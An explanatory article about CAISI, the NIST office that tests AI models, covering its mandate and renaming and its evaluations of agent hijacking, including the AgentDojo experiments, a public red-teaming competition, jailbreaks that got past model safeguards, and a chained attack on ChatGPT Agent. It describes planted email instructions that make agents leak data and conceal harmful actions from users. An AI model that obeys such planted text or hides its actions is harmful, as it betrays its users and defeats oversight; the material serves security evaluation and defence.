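# The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): How the US Government Tests AI Models

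## What CAISI is and what it may do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests artificial intelligence models and writes voluntary guidance on how to measure and secure them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

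American companies voluntarily let CAISI test their unreleased models. CAISI is not a regulator, and no company has to hold a model back because of what CAISI finds.

### From safety institute to standards center

The institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the institute's mission as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. The order also required companies that trained models with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government beforehand and share their safety test results with the Commerce Department, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

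President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The only compulsory part of the arrangement therefore ended more than four months before the AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

The institute had always worked by consent, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it evaluate their major models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks of models, with a focus on watermarking (marking machine-made content so that people can identify it). It also talked to allied governments about letting companies operate on equal terms across borders. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described these aims alongside the new ones when Lutnick announced the change.

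Lutnick's announcement, which MeriTalk dates to 3 June 2025, was combative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is hard to tell which standards he meant, since the institute's guidance was not binding. The list of tasks later in the statement shows more clearly what changed.

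That list does not include watermarking or any general aim of making models safer. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar apparent shift in the administration's wider policy, from AI safety (such as building human values into a system) to AI security (such as protecting a system from cyberattack). The office stayed in NIST, however, and continued to write guidance, sign voluntary agreements and test models for dangerous abilities. Most of its new duties concern other countries. CAISI is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search the adversaries' systems for hidden dangers, and argue against foreign rules that burden American firms.

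### The six tasks

CAISI's first listed task is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. A voluntary standard has force only when someone chooses to rely on it, for instance when a buyer writes it into a contract.

CAISI's next task is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may endanger national security. This task accounts for most of its dealings with American developers. Many of the evaluations are pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its developer releases it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as companies that have submitted models to CAISI for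 security testing.

CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but they follow the words "such as", so the list is open. "Demonstrable" favors harms that somebody can build a test for now (can the model find a flaw in this piece of software?) over harms that people only forecast. The task is also limited to "unclassified" tests. Some of what a tester would want to know about weapons is secret, and CAISI does not lead tests that draw on it.

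CAISI is also tasked with assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. This work is closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing. The mandate doesn't name any adversary, but the only foreign developers in NIST's list of news and publications are DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese.

CAISI must also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come with using adversaries' systems. The statement mentions backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular cue appears. In his introduction, Lutnick speaks of finding vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but this task covers only adversaries' systems. An American model with a backdoor would be just as dangerous to its users. CAISI could presumably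 look for one under its security work, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

CAISI is also to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and carry out tests. This partly makes up for CAISI's restriction to unclassified work, because several of these bodies hold classified knowledge that its own tests cannot use.

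CAISI's remaining task is to represent the United States abroad. It is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The institute also worked internationally, but to cooperate with allies, according to Nextgov. Some of that cooperation continues. NIST's list includes a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

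These tasks are in tension because the same staff who are supposed to secure American dominance also publish the comparisons between American and Chinese models. That is a good reason to check which tests CAISI chose for each comparison and whether an outsider could repeat them, though it isn't evidence that any given measurement is wrong.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, issued a month after Lutnick's statement, was mainly a program of deregulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a call to remove rules that hinder American AI. According to NIST, Trump also used the plan to task CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers. Lutnick had already assigned CAISI essentially the same work, but the instruction now came from the President as well as a cabinet secretary.

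### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI's mandate does not let it demand access to a model, license one, or block a release, so it can only ask developers to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include all frontier developers. A company can therefore truthfully say that the government has tested its model while the public learns little about what the testers found.

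In June 2026 it briefly looked as if this might change. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns the ability of new models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The order called for two things within 60 days, by 1 August.

One was a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of models and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and codebreaking service, decides which models those are. The other was a framework through which a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the model is released to the trusted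 partners, and that release may come well before the public one.

The framework is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) of the order it may not be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. The order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury secretary, the NSA director and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and they must consult several others, including the Commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.

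The law firm Crowell & Moring called the order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date, because it encourages companies to hand over their models, while Biden's order asked for notice and test results. The comparison is fair, but it makes the change look larger than it was, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving NIST access to models under their agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thought the new scheme might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, given the center's technical expertise. If so, the order gives CAISI more work and influence but no new authority.

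The Congressional Research Service wrote that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The same risks apply to CAISI's agreements. The service's report also noted proposals in Congress that would go further, including a bill (H.R. 6356) that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

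The Commerce Department does have a way to take a model out of use. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

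The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The act lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and legally questionable. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without an explanation.

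The episode showed that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, could pull two leading models from the market with a letter, at least for a few weeks. The department's authority to do so came from trade law, and none of CAISI's six tasks gives it that authority. Lutnick's 2025 statement does, however, direct CAISI to coordinate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. A CAISI finding could in principle inform such a decision, but CAISI would not make it.

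### The change of name in 2026

The center's present name comes from Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, found no other consultation cited in the order that followed.

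Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14434, on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and "SI" covers whatever federal law already defines as AI. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

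AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The statutory definition behind "SI" is far wider, covering any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. A spam filter would probably qualify. In federal documents of late 2026, "SI systems" therefore means AI systems, including ordinary ones.

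NIST last modified its general web page on AI on 30 September, the day after the order, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. The center's new name puts "Advancing Innovation" ahead of "Standards". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, nearly word for word. It replaces "AI" with "SI" and the references to the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division, with "NIST staff", but neither edit changes the center's powers or tasks. Further down the same page, the old name still appears in the title of a news item about a Chinese model, "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2".

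Other agencies mix the terms too. Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on the websites of the State and Energy Departments. Outside the federal executive branch, Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The inconsistency is only a nuisance for most offices, but it could become a practical problem for a standards office like CAISI, whose job includes writing guidance that companies can use. International standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs all use "AI", and Wiley warns of consequences if federal terms diverge from them.

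After the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

### The terms of testing

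CAISI's reports use a few technical terms, most of which resemble everyday ideas. The broadest is "evaluation", which is a structured test of what a model can do, what it will do, or what somebody can get it to do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. The comparison is unreliable if some models have been trained on the tasks, just as exam results are unreliable if some pupils have seen the questions in advance. This happens easily because AI models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include a published benchmark and its answers. Testers therefore keep some sets of tasks unpublished, as private benchmarks.

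Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the consent of its owner or tester, to find its weaknesses. Whenever CAISI tries to break a model's defenses, it learns less from a failed attack than from a successful one, which reveals a weakness, because a more skilled attacker might still get through.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. For example, a school's homework assistant might explain the material but refuse to write whole essays. A student who words a request so that the assistant writes the essay anyway has jailbroken it. In CAISI's work, the forbidden request is more likely to be about a cyberattack or a chemical weapon.

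Safeguards against such misuse exist at two levels. Model-level safeguards are behaviors trained into the model itself, such as refusing a harmful request. System-level safeguards are separate components around the model, such as a filter that checks each question and answer and blocks harmful ones. Testers have to know which safeguards were active, because a test of the model alone gives little information about the whole system, and a good filter can hide weak safeguards in the model.

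An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. A developer can change a model it hosts or refuse to serve a user, but it can't recall or control copies that people have downloaded. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the system-level filters and, with some further training, weaken the model-level safeguards. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, so the limits of its mandate matter much less for them.

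An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that it uses to carry out a task in several steps. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in material the agent reads so that it serves the attacker. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, might contain an instruction for the agent to send the stranger the worker's contact list. If the agent does so, the stranger has hijacked it. The user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Testers measure the danger by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. If an agent gives away the list in 11 of 100 trials, the rate is 11%.

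## Testing whether AI agents obey planted instructions

Agent hijacking is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its first experiments on the problem in January 2025.

### How a planted instruction reaches the model

When an office worker asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, the agent's software adds the request to standing instructions that the developer has already written, which describe the agent's job and tools. The software sends both to the model, which responds with a request to use a tool, in this case to open the inbox. The software opens the inbox, pastes the messages below the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which uses all of this text to determine the next step.

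The stranger's message is now in the same input as the developer's instructions and the worker's request. Software usually puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but training only makes the right behavior more likely. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it outputs another request to use the email tool. The request doesn't show what prompted it, so the software carries it out and sends the contact list.

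*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post now credited to CAISI, describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Websites have long had a version of it, in which a visitor types a database command into a box meant for a name. Programmers can prevent that by sending the website's own command to the database separately from the visitor's text. This is harder to do with an agent, because people often want it to act on what it reads. The office worker might well ask it to do whatever the boss's last email requested.

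### The AgentDojo experiments

The institute's staff ran their tests in AgentDojo, an open-source test environment built by researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. AgentDojo simulates four settings and their tools: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the environment measures both how well agents do their ordinary tasks and how well they resist attack. If it measured only resistance, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

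In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the tester hides a malicious one in the data. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task. These experiments tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best at resisting hijacking in AgentDojo's own results.

The staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo before they relied on it. They fixed bugs in its scenarios and connected it to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. They also added three kinds of attack goal that the original lacked:

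- running a program from an untrusted source on the user's computer, which can open the way to a conventional cyberattack;
- sending out user data in bulk, such as all of the user's cloud files;
- sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet.

The agent often carried out the malicious task in all three areas. The institute released its extended version as *AgentDojo-Inspect* for others to use.

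Upgraded Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured them on other tasks from the same workspace, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

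The model was the same in both measurements, so an attack success rate describes a model together with a set of attacks. Someone who had seen only the 11% would have badly misjudged how well Sonnet could resist an attacker who made some effort. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, though nobody had designed them for these. CAISI infers that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the system they target.

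That inference seems reasonable, though all four settings are simulations from the same test environment, and a company's real agent may have filters and approval steps that AgentDojo lacks. The 81% also comes from a single 2024 model, so it doesn't indicate the rate for a current one. Only the size of the gap between old and new attacks generalizes.

An average across different attack goals can mislead too. The institute examined five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some attacks succeeded much more often and others much less. Running a malicious script was both dangerous and frequently successful. Large-scale file theft succeeded less often, but one success would do far more harm than many harmless emails. A buyer would want to see the success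 rate for each goal alongside an assessment of the damage it could cause.

### What repeated attempts add

A language model's output varies by chance, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. AgentDojo, like many test environments, tries each attack only once. When the institute tried each of the five attacks 25 times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

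The rise could be much steeper if the attempts were independent, meaning that the outcome of one did not affect the chances of the next. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would then have a 0.9^25, or about 7%, chance of failing all 25 times, so the attacker would succeed at least once about 93% of the time. With a 57% chance of success per attempt, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion.

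The measured success rate rose no higher than 80% because the 57% was an average over cases that differed from each other. Repeating an attack helps only when its outcome is uncertain. If the model reliably resists an attack in a certain situation, it will probably resist the 25th attempt too, and an attack that reliably works was already counted as a success on the first attempt.

An invented example shows how this could produce the institute's numbers. Of 100 cases, the attack always succeeds in 50, never succeeds in 20, and succeeds about 23% of the time in the other 30. A single attempt at each would give about 57 successes. After 25 attempts at each, the attack would have succeeded at least once in nearly all of the 30 uncertain cases, bringing the total to about 80. The real mixture was surely messier, but any mixture that gives 80% must include a fair number of cases in which the same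 attack hardly ever works.

Whether an attacker gets 25 attempts depends on the situation. Sending 25 emails costs almost nothing, but a spam filter or an alert user might notice them. The institute repeated its attacks without changing the wording. An attacker could change it between attempts and might then succeed in some cases where repetition alone did not help.

### A public competition

Two small teams of government red-teamers can write only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recruited far more attackers through a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Three of its authors work at CAISI.

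Accounts of CAISI's role differ slightly. Gray Swan's announcement, Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), lists CAISI among the organizations that helped design the competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a smaller role, saying that Gray Swan hosted the event and that CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis and would receive data from the competition.

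The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services; in 15, it wrote software; and in 8, it operated a computer through its screen. For each scenario, the organizers wrote a conversation in which the agent was already at work and marked one place, such as an email or a web page, where the participant could insert text. The agent then had one turn to respond.

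To win, a participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the agent mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the final answer concealed it.

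Participants found 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model. The attack success rate was about 3% across all models, ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are much lower than the 81% in the AgentDojo experiment, partly because they measure something different. The 81% is the success rate of the red-teamers' single best attack, while the competition's rates count every attempt, including early drafts that participants abandoned. The competition's concealment requirement lowers its rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but met the remaining conditions in only about half of those.

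For someone who has to defend a system, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded may be more useful than the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 each fell to at least one attack in every scenario they faced. Claude Opus 4.5, with its rate of 0.5%, fell in 13 of 37 (the organizers left four early scenarios out of the final results). Throughout the competition, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so more attempts would presumably have produced more successes.

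More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the benchmark, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer mattered more, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were clearly harder to hijack than the rest.

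Anthropic and OpenAI also helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for some caution. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names. Amazon and Meta helped with the design too, and their models did not rank near the top.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out or guess. This is a good reason to expect lower rates from real attackers, but it doesn't account for differences in skill. The rates are averages over participants of very different ability, and they note that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A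 skilled attacker with the same information would probably beat the average. Real attackers can also spread an attack over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

### Can a fixed set of attacks show that an agent is secure?

A tester who wants to compare many models cannot hold a competition for each one, but can collect attacks once and run them against every model. Critics object that this makes models look more secure than they are, because real attackers adapt to their target. The jump from 11% to 81% supports this objection, but it concerns a single model. The competition allows a broader check, because Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others.

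Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who had only the Qwen attacks would have measured a 0% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 and might have called it immune, although participants had broken it in more than a third of the scenarios.

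Some attacks also worked across many scenarios. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian et al. and CAISI both suspect that models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. If they are right, developers who block each attack as it appears will not fix the underlying weakness.

A fixed collection of attacks can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a report on an earlier and larger competition, describes 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. A little over 60,000 of them succeeded, or about 3%. The organizers then built a benchmark from the results, and the success rate on it was close to 100% for every agent they tested. The rate was so much higher because the benchmark was made up of attacks already known to work, while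 the competition's rate included all the failures.

The makeup of the collection also affects comparisons between models. In Gray Swan's rerun, attacks had a 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5, the lowest for any model, but only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from people who had beaten Opus 4.5. Most came from attempts on weaker models and were unlikely to work on it. The ranking stayed broadly the same as in the competition, with one large exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the worst by a wide margin, but its 45% rate in the rerun was slightly better than those of Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL (53%).

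The objection is right that a low score is ambiguous. If every old attack fails, the agent may be secure, or its developer may have trained it against those attacks. Only new attacks by capable people can help distinguish the two.

Fixed collections of attacks are still useful for cheap, repeatable comparisons and for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. They stay useful longer if the attacks are kept private. Gray Swan published only 95 of its attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. It gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and it hopes to hold new competitions every quarter. However, changing both the models and the attacks makes results harder to compare, because a lower success rate could mean that the models have improved or that the quarter's attackers were less inventive.

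CAISI accepts that tests need to adapt, and says it will use the competition data to improve its own measurements. It has also attacked a finished product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and used a hijacking benchmark called HijackEval in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

### From experiments to guidance

CAISI's experiments showed that agents were easy to hijack but offered companies little advice on what to do about it. On 8 January 2026, a year after the AgentDojo post, the center published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked the public for help. The request cites the post as research that had demonstrated the risk of hijacking.

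The request covers hijacking, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that do harm although nobody has tampered with them, for example by pursuing a goal their developer did not intend. It leaves out ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to commit cyberattacks. Its questions concern the threats, the defenses, how to assess a particular agent, and how to limit and monitor an agent's access. One question is how far companies can already undo an agent's unwanted actions, which would matter a good deal if some hijackings are bound to succeed.

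The public had until 9 March to reply. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviewed the replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. It counted more than 80 substantive ones and found that respondents broadly agreed that hijacking was the greatest threat. Several, including the security company CrowdStrike and the search company Perplexity, argued that training a model to resist is not enough. They wanted at least one fixed control outside the model that works the same way whatever the model has read. In the office example, the email software could refuse to send anything to an address outside the company until the worker approves it. Even if the model obeyed the stranger's message, the software would not send the contact list without that approval.

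Dziemian and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their data and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. Even a robust model could do serious damage in a system that gives it access to everything.

In the *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, asked CAISI to develop rigorous methods for evaluating agents and to publish general guidance on running such evaluations. It also urged NIST to consider supporting test attacks on highly realistic copies of working systems, which would address the main weakness of simulations like AgentDojo.

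CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) in May. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worry about these threats is slowing adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and support for standards. The document summarizes these requests but does not provide the guidance.

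While the request was still open, CAISI launched a broader program, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, invited people to influence the initiative by answering the request. The competition results came out a month later, so they could inform the initiative's work but did not prompt it.

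The initiative has three parts. The first is to help industry write standards for agents and to maintain American leadership in the international bodies that adopt them. The second, which NIST shares with the National Science Foundation, is to encourage open protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents and other software communicate. The third is to research security and identity, where identity means that a system can tell which agent is contacting it, whom the agent is acting for and what it is allowed to do. This research will include security evaluations to help consumers compare agents, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

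Promoting American technology is an aim throughout this work. The announcement refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and treats security largely as a condition for wider adoption. It does not specify whether promotion or security should come first if a test showed that a popular American agent was not ready for some use.

The program has so far produced consultations and some preparatory work. CAISI planned meetings with particular industries from April onward to learn what was holding back their use of agents. NIST's cybersecurity staff wrote about agent identity in Fisher's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026).

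*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a NIST draft dated 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defenses against them. It is the closest NIST has come to a reference work on hijacking, and NIST says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents. Two of its five authors, Maia Hamin of NIST and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, also worked on the competition paper. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. Its common vocabulary should make test results easier to compare, but the draft doesn't set a level of resistance that agents must reach.

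In October the center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued final but voluntary guidance on a related problem: agents that break out of the limits their operators have set. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) covers only actions that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" told the agent to take. A hijacked agent follows an adversary's instructions, so the guidance does not cover it, and a company would have to treat the hijacking as an ordinary security incident. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST in their replies that existing definitions of an incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

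In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's news and publications still included no guideline on protecting agents from hijacking and no general comparison of agents for consumers. But CAISI has published comparisons of Chinese and American models that include hijacking tests.

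## Security tests of OpenAI and Anthropic products

Unlike developers of open-weight models, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their leading models, so CAISI needs their help to test a model before its release or to study the filters around it. The companies provide this help under voluntary agreements.

### What the agreements provide

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed the first two agreements, which were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson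 (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that the memoranda are not legally binding, so the institute would have had no claim against a company that sent its model late or withheld it.

CAISI has since renegotiated both memoranda. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said the renegotiated terms reflect Lutnick's directions to CAISI and the AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't quote the terms, but it refers to national security, "voluntary product improvements" and international competition, whereas the 2024 announcement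 was mostly about safety.

Under the May agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do research with the companies. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers directly measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. If a model refuses to break into a practice network, for example, the tester learns something about its safeguards but nothing about its hacking ability, which an attacker with a good jailbreak might be able to use.

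The agreements also support testing in classified environments, although CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes and which consists of government experts on AI and national security.

The companies keep the important decisions. Neither announcement says that they must submit every model, allow a minimum time for testing, or fix the flaws CAISI finds, or that CAISI may publish its results. Nothing in either announcement would stop a company from releasing a model before CAISI finishes testing it.

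### Two tests with published results

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release and published the results a few weeks later. The first was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American institute also used in its hijacking experiments. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which in most cases got past the model's built-in safeguards. The British testers added some jailbreaks of their own and had similar success. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

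The second model was OpenAI's o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the American cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, each percentage has a standard error of about eight points, so the gap alone is weak evidence that o1 was better. But o1 also solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had, which is stronger evidence. In the other areas, o1 performed about as well as existing models. The institutes did not test its safeguards.

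The technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), warned readers not to take the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release", because the institutes had tested an early version for a limited time. That version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and had trouble using tools, which the testers partly worked around. The institutes also spent much less on running the models than paying people to do the same tasks would have cost. More time or money might have brought out more ability, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

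### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI began working with OpenAI to test a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, by attacking it. The agent, which OpenAI released that month, carries out tasks for a user on a remote computer and can act on websites where the user has logged in. An attacker who took it over could therefore act on those websites as the user.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a CAISI team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security had access to the product before its release and used it to learn how the system was built. The team then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities, both traditional security flaws in the software around the model. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and pose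 as the user on other websites.

CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other security measures in OpenAI's product. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this misjudgment to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. After further analysis, the team found it could bypass those measures by combining the two flaws with agent hijacking. The complete attack succeeded about 50% of the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

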